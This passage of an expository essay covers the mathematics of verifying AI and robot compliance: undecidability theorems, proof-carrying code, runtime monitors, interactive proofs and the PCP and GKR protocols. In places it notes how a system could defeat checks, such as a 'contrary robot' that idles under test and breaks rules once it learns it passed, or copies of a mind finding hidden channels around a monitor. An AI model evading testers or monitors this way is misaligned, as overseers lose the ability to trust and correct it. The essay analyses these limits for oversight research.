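Putting a time limit in the rule itself removes the undecidability but not all of the difficulty. For any number of steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within that number. People who trust the checker have a short proof of this, but an accurate checker must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost as long as the limit. Pérez-Acle's result about bounded runs was similar, but Panigrahy and Sharan also show that the answer may be easy to prove for someone who starts from a different assumption.

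Another proposed limit depends on the complexity of what a system does, rather than the length of its program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, whereas a million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes the input, output and policy of a single AI interaction as one string, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions whose complexity exceeds a given bound. If so, even proof-carrying output would fail for sufficiently complex cases.

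Hasan's theorem is narrower than this conclusion. It shows that, for large enough n, T proves no statement of the form "x complies, and x has complexity greater than n". If it did, a program could search through the proofs in T until it found such a statement, and then print x. The program needs only a description of T and the number n, so its length would be a constant plus roughly log n. For large n this is less than n, which contradicts the claim that x has complexity greater than n.

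This argument depends entirely on the second half of the statement. It is essentially a theorem that Chaitin published in 1974, with compliance added, and it doesn't prevent T from proving "x complies" alone. Suppose an agent with a $100 refund limit receives a message containing a million random digits and pays a refund of $40. The interaction is very complex, but comparing 40 with 100 is enough to prove that the agent stayed within its limit. Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output as a remedy. Some fixed checker would have to accept those proofs, so the remedy couldn't work if the argument's conclusion were true.

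### Robots and their testers

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute something and may stop. It doesn't apply directly to robots or digital minds, because they keep running and react to their surroundings. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) prove a version that applies to such systems.

Their robot repeats a cycle. It reads signals from its sensors, does a limited amount of computing, and then either acts or idles. A run is an endless sequence of situations and responses, and the robot complies with a rule if every run it can produce does. The theorem requires the rule to be non-trivial and also what they call regular. A rule is regular if it meets two conditions:

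- A run that breaks the rule still breaks it after a period of idling is added at the start.
- A run of endless idling that breaks the rule still breaks it after a period of any other activity is added at the start.

No algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether the robot complies with such a rule. The proof resembles the one about the safe. If idling complies with the rule, the proof uses a robot that idles while simulating some machine M, a few steps per cycle. If M halts, the robot then behaves like one that breaks the rule. If idling breaks the rule, the proof uses a robot that simulates M while behaving like one that complies, then idles forever if M halts. In both cases, the robot complies exactly when M never halts.

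Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that the compliant robots don't form a semi-decidable set. They don't give the argument, but the result follows from the same construction, because a procedure that confirmed every compliant robot would also confirm that each non-halting machine never halts. This matters more for a proof requirement than undecidability does, because it means that for every regular, non-trivial rule, including "answer every request", some compliant robots have no proof of compliance.

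Some ordinary rules aren't regular. One example is a rule that a robot must keep still for its first ten cycles while its sensors warm up. It isn't regular because a run in which the robot moves too early would comply if ten idle cycles came first. The rule is also decidable, since a checker can try every combination of signals for ten cycles. A duty to register within a month of starting work isn't regular either, because a robot that registers and then idles has complied. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen treat it as easy to see that being ethical and being legal are regular properties. This is plausible for simple prohibitions but not for a whole legal code that includes deadlines, although a similar proof would probably work for any code that also contains simple prohibitions.

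The theorem also assumes that the robots have unlimited memory or can hand over computations to an outside machine that has it. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, an earlier report by the same researchers (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), makes the same assumption for its first result but drops it for a later one about interactions between robots. The robots in that report do not learn, but this does not weaken the results, since a checker that has to be right about every robot has to be right about those that don't learn.

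Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's second theorem is that no tester is right about every robot, even when the tester can run experiments on the robot as well as read its full program. The tester chooses situations to put the robot in for a finite time, and then has to answer yes or no. The tester need not be an algorithm, and could be a panel of experts with any powers of insight.

When idling complies with the rule, a contrary robot is enough to prove this. The robot idles during the test and watches for the verdict. If the tester says the robot complies, it breaks the rule. If the tester says it doesn't, the robot keeps idling forever and so complies. The full proof also requires that the verdict not depend on which situations the tester chose, a condition that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit is quite strong.

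The proof requires the robot to learn the verdict, so a tester could defeat it by keeping the verdict secret. That would be hard in practice. If the tester is a program, the robot may be able to run a copy and predict the verdict. And if an overseer releases only the minds that pass, a mind that finds itself released knows it has passed.

A more serious limitation is that the tester has to give a definite verdict on every robot, whereas a proof checker's rejection establishes only that the robot has not supplied a valid proof. The contrary robot would be rejected and keep idling, so the checker would have refused a compliant robot without certifying anything false. The theorem therefore does not rule out a checker that never certifies a violator, provided the overseer accepts that some compliant robots will fail.

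### Minds built to be provable

These theorems concern arbitrary programs, but as Omohundro remarked in reply to Dickson, nobody needs to verify software in general. Engineers can choose to build systems that have proofs.

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), described how a computer could safely run programs from strangers in this way:

1. The host, the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
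2. The producer writes a program, together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host calculates a logical formula from the program's text. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
4. The host checks that the producer's proof does prove this formula, and then runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

The host has to trust only its own policy and a simple checker, not the producer, and it doesn't need any cryptography. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

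Necula's main example is a short machine-language routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only memory it is entitled to. Because the routine contains a loop, the producer must supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop begins. Here the invariant is that one storage location holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. With the invariant, the host can calculate the formula in a single pass through the program.

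No general method finds a suitable invariant for every loop, so the problem is still undecidable. Necula leaves the task of finding invariants to the program's producer, who is more likely to know why the program is safe. If a safe program has no proof, or none that anyone can find, the programmer has to write it differently. That is reasonable to ask of the author of a short routine, but nobody writes the billions of numbers in a neural network one by one, so its developers may have no explanation of its safety on which to base a proof.

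Restricting the programming language makes proofs easier to find. In a type-safe language, a program can't treat one kind of data as another, for example by using a number as a memory address, and for some policies a compiler can produce the proof automatically. A stricter language might require a fixed limit on every loop, so that every program stops. But some programs that always stop can't be written in such a language, including an interpreter that can run any program in the language. If the interpreter could be written, so could a program that takes the text of any program, runs that program on that same text, and adds one to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to output a number one greater than its own output. A digital mind written in such a language could still run programs it had written, but only up to a limit set in advance.

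Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that AI developers should build systems that always stop. They start from a finite set of components and ways of combining them that provably preserve the desired property, so anything built from these also has it. The choice of combinations matters because a module that reads private files and a module that sends messages may each be harmless, while a system that connects them leaks secrets.

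A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs, so compliance is decidable. This is impractical because a message of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2^8000 possibilities. Melo and colleagues state more generally that a guarantee of halting makes other properties decidable, but this holds only if the size of the input is also limited. For example, a variant of the Goldbach program could take one even number of any length as input and test it. It would halt on every input, but whether any input would make it open the safe would still depend on the conjecture.

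Loops are a problem for this approach because an agent can run forever even if the network inside it always finishes. A language model produces one piece of text at a time, and an agent calls the model repeatedly until it reaches some goal. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a goal with a growing penalty for time, so that stopping eventually becomes the better choice. The penalty is much weaker than the counter because it works only if the system pursues the stated goal, which would also have to be proved.

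Melo and colleagues point out that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned. A system that must halt also can't run indefinitely, which they compare to biological mortality. This is no loss for a spam filter, but for a digital mind it could mean a fixed lifespan or a life in separate episodes.

Limiting memory has a similar effect. Every compliant mind with a fixed amount of memory has a proof in T, because T can prove the result of any finite calculation. The remaining problem is the length of the proof. Melo and colleagues recommend limiting the analysis to about 2^80 steps, enough to check every configuration of only 80 bits of memory, or ten characters of text. Anything resembling a mind would need a proof that exploits its structure instead of checking its configurations one by one.

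All of these methods require freedom to choose the program's design. The makers of a brain emulation would have much less of that freedom, because their program has to reproduce how a particular brain works, even if that is hard to reason about.

### What a monitor can enforce

An overseer who can't change the mind's design can still control what the mind can do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors, which watch a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. A monitor doesn't need to predict whether the program will ever open the safe, because it only has to act when the program is about to do so.

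Suppose the contradiction-searching mind runs behind a monitor that blocks every attempt to open the safe. T contains a proof that the mind and monitor together never open it, because that depends only on how the monitor works and not on whether T is consistent. The mind loses nothing, because it was never going to open the safe. But the proof doesn't show what the mind would do without the monitor, so it doesn't satisfy an overseer who wants the mind itself to be trustworthy.

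Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude from their theorems that "ethical governors", devices that keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs, cannot exist. This doesn't follow, because the theorems are about judging whether a robot will always comply, whereas a governor only has to recognize a forbidden action before the robot carries it out. Recognizing one may be hard if the rule is vague, but it is easy for the rule about the safe.

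Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety rules, which prohibit something from ever happening, such as a rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. To enforce that rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. Monitors of this kind can't enforce rules that compare different runs, such as the earlier rule about race, because a monitor has access only to the current run.

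A monitor also can't enforce every safety rule. If a program must not make anyone wait for more than a minute, stopping the program doesn't keep the minute from running out. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) adds cases in which the monitor acts too late. For example, a rule might forbid a program from using shared equipment after announcing that it has finished with it. If the monitor can't block the use itself, it can detect that the announcement was false only when the program uses the equipment again, and by then the equipment may belong to someone else.

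| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | It can block the action at the last moment |
| Send no message after reading a file | Yes | It only has to remember whether the program has read a file |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No finite record shows a violation |
| Answer every request within 1,000 of the program's own steps | Yes | A program that has stopped takes no more steps |
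| Answer every request within a minute | No | Time passes even when the program has stopped |
| Behave as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | A violation depends on what the program would have done without the file |

Stopping the program can be a poor way to enforce a rule. Under the rule about 1,000 steps, the monitor prevents a late answer, but the program then gives no answer at all. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service, and the monitor stops the seller from doing anything else before providing it. The seller can still shut down and keep the money. A monitor may also interrupt a task halfway, which is a problem if a robot is carrying a hot pan. Melo and colleagues propose a less drastic method, an output filter that checks each output with a judge function and replaces any that fails with a safe default. The filter takes extra computing time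 and makes the system less useful whenever the default is a worse answer. Someone also still has to write the judge function.

Monitors also depend on assumptions about their surroundings. According to Schneider, a monitor must see every relevant action, be able to stop the program, and be out of the program's reach. Even the rule about messages requires the designer to identify every way of sending one, including any deep within the system. This is hard when the program is a mind that may be better than the designer at finding ways to send messages.

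A rewriter, which alters a program before it runs, can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues give the rule about the secret file as an example. The rewriter changes the program so that the secret file is missing from any list of files it requests. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. The rewriter never has to determine which kind of program it is changing. Some rules are beyond any rewriter too, but the method can enforce much more than prohibitions. Applying it to a digital mind would mean editing the mind, or what it can perceive, without first establishing that it would have done anything wrong.

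## Theorems on interactive proofs

Monitors and rewriters control what a program does without proving anything about the program itself. An overseer who wants a proof can bound the rule so that compliance becomes decidable. An example is "no 300-bit message makes the program pay more than $100 within its first million steps". A checker could test this rule by trying all 2^300 messages (about 2 × 10^90). An interactive proof can replace those trials with 300 short exchanges.

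### Claims without a short certificate

Violations of a bounded rule are easy to demonstrate. Anyone who knows a message that makes the program overpay can give it to the checker, who runs the program once to confirm the overpayment. The message is a certificate, and NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly.

Compliance is harder to prove because it means that no such message exists. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Anyone can prove that a network has such a route by showing it, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every network that has none.

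Nobody has proved that these certificates don't exist, either. Such a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

The crudest way to check a rule is to try all 2^n inputs, but no one has proven that every method needs that many steps. Researchers long conjectured that a standard search problem of this kind takes exponential time by any method. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

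### From logic to arithmetic

Arithmetization replaces a logical condition with a polynomial that has the same value whenever the inputs are bits. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not p" becomes 1 − p, "p and q" becomes pq, and "p or q" becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

The violation formula for the household robot's stopping rule, g = a(1 − a)x3 with a = x1(1 − x2), already has this form. It equals 1 on inputs that break the rule and 0 on the rest, so its sum over all eight inputs is the number of violations. The module complies exactly when the sum is 0.

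Polynomials are useful here because their variables can take values other than 0 and 1. Setting x1 to 5 doesn't describe any request to stop, but the polynomial still has a value there. Two different one-variable polynomials whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. So if a prover sends a false polynomial, it will differ from the true one almost everywhere, and a random test point will probably reveal the difference.

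The calculations use integers modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The prime must be larger than the number of inputs, since otherwise a nonzero number of violations could be a multiple of p and have remainder 0. For eight inputs, 97 is large enough.

### The sumcheck protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the sumcheck protocol in 1990. Both parties know a polynomial g in n variables, and the prover claims that its sum over all 2^n combinations of bits is v. They proceed as follows:

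1. The prover leaves the first variable open, sums g over both values of every other variable, and sends the resulting polynomial s(X).
2. The verifier checks that s contains no higher power of X than g allows, and that s(0) + s(1) = v.
3. The verifier picks a random number r modulo p and sends it to the prover. They set the first variable to r, and the prover's claim is now that the remaining sum equals s(r).
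4. They repeat these steps for each remaining variable. At the end, the verifier calculates g at the random point and accepts if the result matches the last claimed value.

Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms in the sum. The verifier has to evaluate g only once.

For the robot's module, the prover claims that the sum is 0. In the first round, x1 becomes X. When x2 = 1, a is 0 and the terms vanish. When x2 = 0, a is X, and summing over x3 gives X(1 − X), or X − X². The whole run, with random challenges of 5, 3 and 2, is:

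| Round | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | Challenge | New claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X − X² | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 | −20, or 77 modulo 97 |
| 2 | −20 + 45X − 25X² | −20 + 0 = −20, or 77 | 3 | −110, or 84 |
| 3 | 84X | 0 + 84 = 84 | 2 | 168, or 71 |

The verifier then computes g(5, 3, 2). Here a = 5(1 − 3) = −10 and 1 − a = 11, so g = −10 × 11 × 2 = −220, which is 71 modulo 97. This matches the last claimed value, so the verifier accepts.

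### How the protocol catches a false claim

For the faulty module that continues whenever the task is urgent, the violation formula is a·x3. The true sum is 1 because the module breaks the rule on one of the eight inputs. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0.

The true first polynomial is X, but sending it would expose the lie, since its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover needs a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, such as 1 − 2X. This equals X only when 3X = 1, which modulo 97 means X = 65. If the verifier happens to choose 65, the prover's new claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and pass.

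Any other challenge leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. Suppose the challenges are again 5, 3 and 2:

- After the challenge of 5, the prover's polynomial gives 1 − 10 = −9, or 88, while the true value is 5.
- The prover sends 88 − 88X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 88 as required. The challenge of 3 gives 18, while the true value is 87.
- The prover sends 18X. The challenge of 2 gives 36.
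- The verifier computes g(5, 3, 2) = −20, or 77, and rejects.

In each round, at most one of the 97 possible challenges lets a cheating prover escape detection. The prover's chance of cheating successfully over all three rounds is therefore at most 3/97, or about 3.1%, however much computing power it has.

In general, the bound is nd/p, where d is the highest power of any one variable. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, used the proof-checking program Isabelle to verify a slightly looser bound, which is based on the polynomial's total degree and gives 9/97 here. They also verified that an honest prover with a true claim always passes.

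A larger prime makes cheating much harder. With p = 2^61 − 1, the chance of fooling the verifier about the faulty module is at most 1.3 × 10^-18. The number of rounds grows far more slowly than the number of inputs:

| Input bits | Inputs to try directly | Sumcheck rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | 300 |

With 300 bits, the prime must exceed 2^300 so that the count of violations can't wrap around to 0. If no variable has a power above 10, the prover sends at most 3,300 numbers, and a false claim succeeds with probability below 10^-86. The verifier must evaluate g once, so the formula for g must be reasonably short. For a program with many steps, the formula can include extra variables for the program's intermediate states, which adds rounds.

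In the protocol for telling two graphs apart, the verifier had to keep its coin tosses secret. Sumcheck challenges can be public, but the prover must not be able to predict them. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 5 could send 21 + 55X for the faulty module. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 97, which is 0 modulo 97, and its value at 5 matches the true polynomial's. The prover could then answer the remaining rounds honestly and pass.

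### What one prover can establish

Sumcheck deals with claims about every input. Some rules also require that something remain possible, such as "whatever the robot does, the supervisor has a response that stops it within 50 moves". This rule alternates between "for every move" and "there is a response", like the claim that one player can force a win in chess.

Soon after sumcheck appeared, Shamir extended the method to claims of this form and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer by questioning one prover. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes.

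Arithmetizing "for every bit x" means multiplying the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1. Arithmetizing "there is a bit x" means combining those values with the formula for "or". Each combination can double the powers of the other variables, so after 50 of them a polynomial could be far too long to send. Replacing x², x³ and so on with x between steps prevents this. The replacement doesn't change the polynomial's values when x is a bit, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and the verifier can check it in additional rounds.

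IP = PSPACE also covers rules without a time limit. Suppose a closed machine has m bits for its program and memory. It might run for 2^m steps before opening the safe, but simulating it takes little more than m bits, so deciding whether it ever opens the safe is a problem in PSPACE. A prover can therefore convince a verifier that the machine will never open the safe, with the verifier running in time polynomial in m. However, even a modest polynomial can be impractical at the scale of a mind. If m is 10^15, a verifier that needs m² steps needs 10^30.

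The theorem also limits what one prover can establish. A computer with polynomial memory can work through the possible conversations one at a time, reusing the same memory, and calculate the best chance any prover has of being accepted. Given enough time, it can decide every problem in IP without a prover's help. Interaction with one prover therefore can't make an undecidable question checkable, though it does make some decidable questions much easier to check.

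### Questioning two provers separately

A verifier can check more if it questions two provers who can't communicate with each other. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier asks the other.

Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗ = RE*, illustrate this with a graph whose points the provers claim to have divided into two groups, so that at least 90% of the lines run between the groups. Every point has the same number of lines, and the verifier knows that if the claim is false, no division achieves more than 60%. The protocol is:

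1. The verifier picks a line at random. It sends each prover one of the line's two endpoints, making an independent random choice for each.
2. Each prover answers 0 or 1 to say which group its point is in.
3. If both provers received the same point, the verifier accepts if their answers match. If they received different points, it accepts if their answers differ.

The provers receive the same point half the time. Honest provers always pass in that case and pass at least 90% of the time otherwise, so they pass at least 95% of the time overall. If no division achieves more than 60%, no strategy passes more than 90% of the time. The verifier can tell these two cases apart by repeating the test. A single prover who saw both points could always give the required answers without having any division in mind.

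The verifier reads only two bits of the division in each test, so the division could be enormous. Babai, Fortnow and Lund built on this advantage to prove that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning several separated provers. NEXP is like NP, but its certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Its problems are still decidable, since one could try every certificate up to the maximum length.

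Two copies of a digital mind could act as the provers. It wouldn't matter that they think alike, because the theorem allows them to plan together. But the overseer would have to keep them from communicating during the questioning, which could be difficult if they are good at finding hidden channels. Agreement alone also proves little, because two copies that always answered 0 would agree every time but fail the graph test whenever they received different points.

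### Entangled provers and the halting problem

Separated provers can do better at some tests if they share entangled quantum particles. Measuring these particles can give correlated results that no plan agreed in advance could reproduce, though the provers can't use the particles to send messages. In a standard example, the verifier sends each prover a random bit, and the provers win if their answers differ when both bits are 1 and match otherwise. Without entanglement they can win at most 75% of the time, but with it they can win about 85%.

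Ji and colleagues proved that letting provers share entanglement extends what a verifier can check to every semi-decidable problem. Entanglement might instead have made the verifier's task harder by helping dishonest provers. The theorem is written MIP∗ = RE, where the asterisk stands for entanglement and RE is the class of semi-decidable problems. For any machine M, the verifier can efficiently construct a two-prover game. If M halts, the provers have a strategy that always wins. If M never halts, no strategy wins more than half the time, so repeated play exposes a false claim that M halts.

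The proof starts from games that the provers can win if M halts within n steps. A compression procedure converts these into games that the provers can win if M halts within 2^n steps, without a matching increase in the verifier's work. Repeating the procedure removes the step limit. The verifier's time depends on the length of M's program, not on how long M runs.

The provers can't in general convince the verifier that a machine M never halts. A computer could search through ever larger and more precise strategies for a game, and would eventually find a good one if one existed. So the provers can establish only semi-decidable claims, and "M never halts" is not semi-decidable.

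Entangled provers could therefore prove that a digital mind's program will someday open the safe, but not, in general, that it never will. Under a rule such as "ring the bell at least once", the record of a run can already prove compliance, but it may be immensely long, and with entangled provers the verifier would not have to read it.

These results depend on the standard mathematical model of entanglement, in which each prover has a separate quantum system. In the more general commuting-operator model, the provers act on one system, and the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, proved that this reverses the result: provers can convince a verifier that a machine never halts, but not in general that it halts. This isn't a practical way to prove compliance, because any device made of finitely many quantum bits fits the standard model. According to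 Lin, one known game could in theory distinguish the models by experiment, but its sets of questions and answers have around 10^20 members.

The proof of MIP∗ = RE is unusually difficult, and its original version relied on an earlier result whose proof had a gap. Ji and colleagues repaired the MIP∗ = RE proof by substituting a weaker result. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a machine-checked proof of the substitute. The work took 63 days, produced 126,367 lines of code, and corrected two conditions in the published theorem. Vidick, who co-wrote the original paper, has since completed a machine-checked proof of MIP∗ = RE itself.

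### What an honest prover must compute

These theorems protect the verifier against provers with unlimited power, but an honest prover may also need enormous power to complete the protocol.

| Protocol | Claims it covers | What the honest prover needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | How many inputs break a bounded rule | Sums over as many as 2^(n−1) inputs |
| One prover (IP) | Problems solvable with polynomial memory | Polynomial memory, but possibly exponential time |
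| Two separated provers (MIP) | Claims with exponentially long certificates | The ability to find such a certificate |
| Two entangled provers (MIP∗) | Any semi-decidable claim, such as "this machine halts" | Entanglement that grows with the machine's running time |

Knowing why a program complies may not make the prover's messages much easier to compute. The robot's module complies because, for every input, either a or 1 − a is 0. But the prover's first message was 1 · (X − X²), where the 1 is the number of settings of the other two inputs for which the task is urgent and changing x1 changes a. The only such setting is x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. If a were a complicated formula with 300 inputs, the prover would have to count all such settings, even though the argument for compliance would still take one line. A mind with a short ordinary proof should send that proof instead.

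This kind of counting can be as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that calculating the permanent, a certain sum of products of the numbers in a square table, is equally hard, and that nobody knows whether it can be done in polynomial time. In November 2026, Anthropic proved that polynomial-size circuits that only add and multiply cannot do it, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. This rules out one efficient way for a prover to work, but ordinary computers can also perform other operations, such as inspecting individual bits of a number.

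A proof requirement based on these protocols could therefore reject a compliant mind because it lacks the computing power to prove its compliance. Wang identifies the honest prover's running time as the main limitation of sumcheck for general computations. Later protocols reduce that time by restricting the claims that can be proved.

### Carlson's proposal for proving AGI safety

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) proposed using interactive proofs to establish the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities that could exceed those of people. People would verify the first generation of AGI, and each generation would verify the next, more powerful one.

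Carlson lists four necessary conditions: a property to prove, an interactive method for proving it, a representation of the property that suits the method, and a suitable source of random numbers. The theorems offer many methods but can't supply the property or its representation, which together amount to a compliance predicate. Carlson admits that, in general, nobody can yet state the relevant ethical axioms precisely.

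The proposed representation assigns a prime number to each axiom and rule of the AGI's behaviour control system, and encodes a behaviour as the product of the primes it uses. In Carlson's example, a robot reaches the question "Is task ethical?" through steps numbered 2, 3, 3 and 31, so the code is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Carlson counts a behaviour as forbidden if its code shares no factor with the system's primes.

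The code 558 is divisible by 31, so the robot must have reached the question about ethics, but the code doesn't show how it answered. Multiplication also loses the order of the steps. Carlson acknowledges this but considers it irrelevant to testing whether a number is prime. The order is relevant to conduct, though, because a robot that acts first and asks afterwards would get the same code as one that asks first.

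In one of Carlson's tests, the verifier picks behaviours at random. The prover tests whether each behaviour's code is prime and, if it isn't, shows how the behaviour follows from the axioms. The verifier hardly needs a powerful prover for this, because dividing a number by each prime in a known list is easy.

Random sampling also loses the main advantage of interactive proofs. Suppose exactly one 300-bit input makes a mind break a rule. A trillion random trials would find it with probability less than 10^-77. In sumcheck, that single violation changes the sum from 0 to 1, and a prover who claims 0 will almost certainly fail. Carlson describes sumcheck's general approach of reducing a hard claim to easier ones, but the sampling tests don't use it.

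Soundness limits how often the verifier accepts false claims, so the number of mistakes depends on how many claims are false. Carlson is therefore right that an error rate of 2^-100 doesn't mean an accepted behaviour has a 2^-100 chance of being unsafe. If every mind that applied for approval were unsafe, every approved mind would be unsafe too, however small the error rate. For the same reason, Carlson's alternative reading, that we should expect one false acceptance in 2^100 tests, is also inaccurate.

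A more promising suggestion is to check whether someone has tampered with an AGI's ethics module by comparing it with a stored reference copy. Carlson would represent both as simple flowcharts that examine each input at most once on any path, convert them to polynomials, and compare their values at random points. If the two modules behave differently on even one input, their polynomials will probably give different values. This is a sound way to compare the behaviour of programs whose texts differ. But Carlson has the prover evaluate both polynomials, and a dishonest prover could report two equal numbers. The verifier should evaluate them instead, which is quick for flowcharts of this kind. Even then, a match would show only that the module behaves like the reference copy, which might itself be unsafe.

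Carlson concludes that these methods are necessary but not sufficient for human safety. They are clearly not sufficient, but Carlson gives no good reason to think they are necessary. Proof-carrying code, for example, requires no interaction.

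## Theorems on spot-checked proofs and delegated computation

Proof-carrying code requires the host to read the whole proof, and sumcheck can require exponential work from an honest prover. Other theorems show that a verifier can check a very long proof by reading a few random positions, and that, after running a computation, a prover can prove its result in polynomial time.

### The PCP theorem

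The complete record of a computation proves its result, but checking every step takes as long as repeating the computation. Checking a small sample of steps is unreliable, because a single wrong step can change the result and the sample will probably miss it. Encoding the record can spread such a mistake over many positions.

Suppose a program receives four bits, x1 to x4, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. It keeps a running total modulo 2 and records the four totals, w1 to w4. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the totals are 1, 1, 0, 1 and the output is 1. A dishonest prover claims that the output is 0 and bases its proof on the false record 1, 1, 0, 0. A correct record meets five conditions: each of the four totals equals the previous total plus the new bit, and the last total equals the claimed output. The false record fails only the fourth condition.

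Instead of the record, the prover supplies a table with an entry for each of the 16 possible sets of totals. Each entry gives the sum of its set modulo 2. The verifier then does the following:

1. Pick a random set of the five conditions, such as the second and fourth, and add them together. The second is w1 + w2 + x2 = 0 and the fourth is w3 + w4 + x4 = 0, so the combined condition is w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 + x2 + x4 = 0.
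2. Read the table's entry for w1 + w2 + w3 + w4.
3. Add x2 + x4, which is 1, and reject unless the result is 0.

The dishonest prover's entry is 0, so the result is 1 and the verifier rejects. An honest prover's entry would be 1, so the result would be 0.

The combined condition fails whenever the verifier's random set contains an odd number of failed conditions, which is true of exactly half of all sets, whether one condition fails or all five do. Reading one entry therefore detects the lie half the time, and 20 independent tests all miss it less than once in a million. The odds would be the same for a record with a million steps.

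Programs that also multiply bits need a second table for products, and the verifier must test that both tables are genuine. It tests each table by reading the entries for two random sets and for the set of items in exactly one of them. In a genuine table, the third entry is the sum of the other two.

These tables are far too long to be practical, since each extra step doubles the length of the first one. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Arora, Safra and others proved in 1992, shows that a proof of polynomial length is enough. It is written NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]. For a claim of length n from any problem in NP, the verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a fixed number of bits of the proof. It always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it rejects any string offered for a false claim at least half the time. *Verifying computations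 without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) reports that later refinements reduced the number of bits to three. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) borrows an illustration from Quanta magazine, in which a restaurant could reformat the bill for a million diners so that a few queries would show whether the total was right.

The theorem helps with one of the problems with proof length discussed earlier. If a digital mind has an ordinary proof of its compliance that is a billion pages long, it can encode the proof so that the overseer needs to read only a few bits. The mind still has to find the proof and write it out, and the theorem doesn't help compliant minds that have no proof.

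The encoded proof must also be fixed before the prover learns which positions the verifier will read. In the example, a prover who knew that the verifier would read w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 could answer 1 and pass. The overseer could prevent this by storing the whole encoded proof, but it may be too long to send or store.

### Delegating a computation layer by layer

One solution is to use interaction, so that each answer restricts what the prover can say next. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) gives such a protocol, known as GKR, in which the honest prover is efficient. It treats a computation as a circuit, made of gates that add or multiply, arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output. The two parties then work backwards, turning a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before it, until they reach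 a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly.

Take a circuit that computes (x1 + x2)(x3 + x4) modulo 97, with input 1, 2, 3, 4. The middle layer contains 3 and 7, so the output is 21. Suppose a dishonest prover claims 22:

1. The prover has to send a formula for a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 are the two middle values. The true line is 3 + 4t. The prover sends 2 + 9t, whose values are 2 and 11, because these multiply to 22.
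2. The verifier picks a random t, say 5. The prover's line gives 47.
3. The verifier computes the true line's value at 5 from the input, as −4(x1 + x2) + 5(x3 + x4) = 23, and rejects.

The two lines agree only at t = 39, so the verifier catches the lie on all but one of the 97 possible challenges. In a deeper circuit, the verifier couldn't compute the true value directly from the input, and the prover would have to defend the false value 47 with another false claim about the next layer toward the input. Wang explains that an error in one layer forces an error in the next, all the way to the input.

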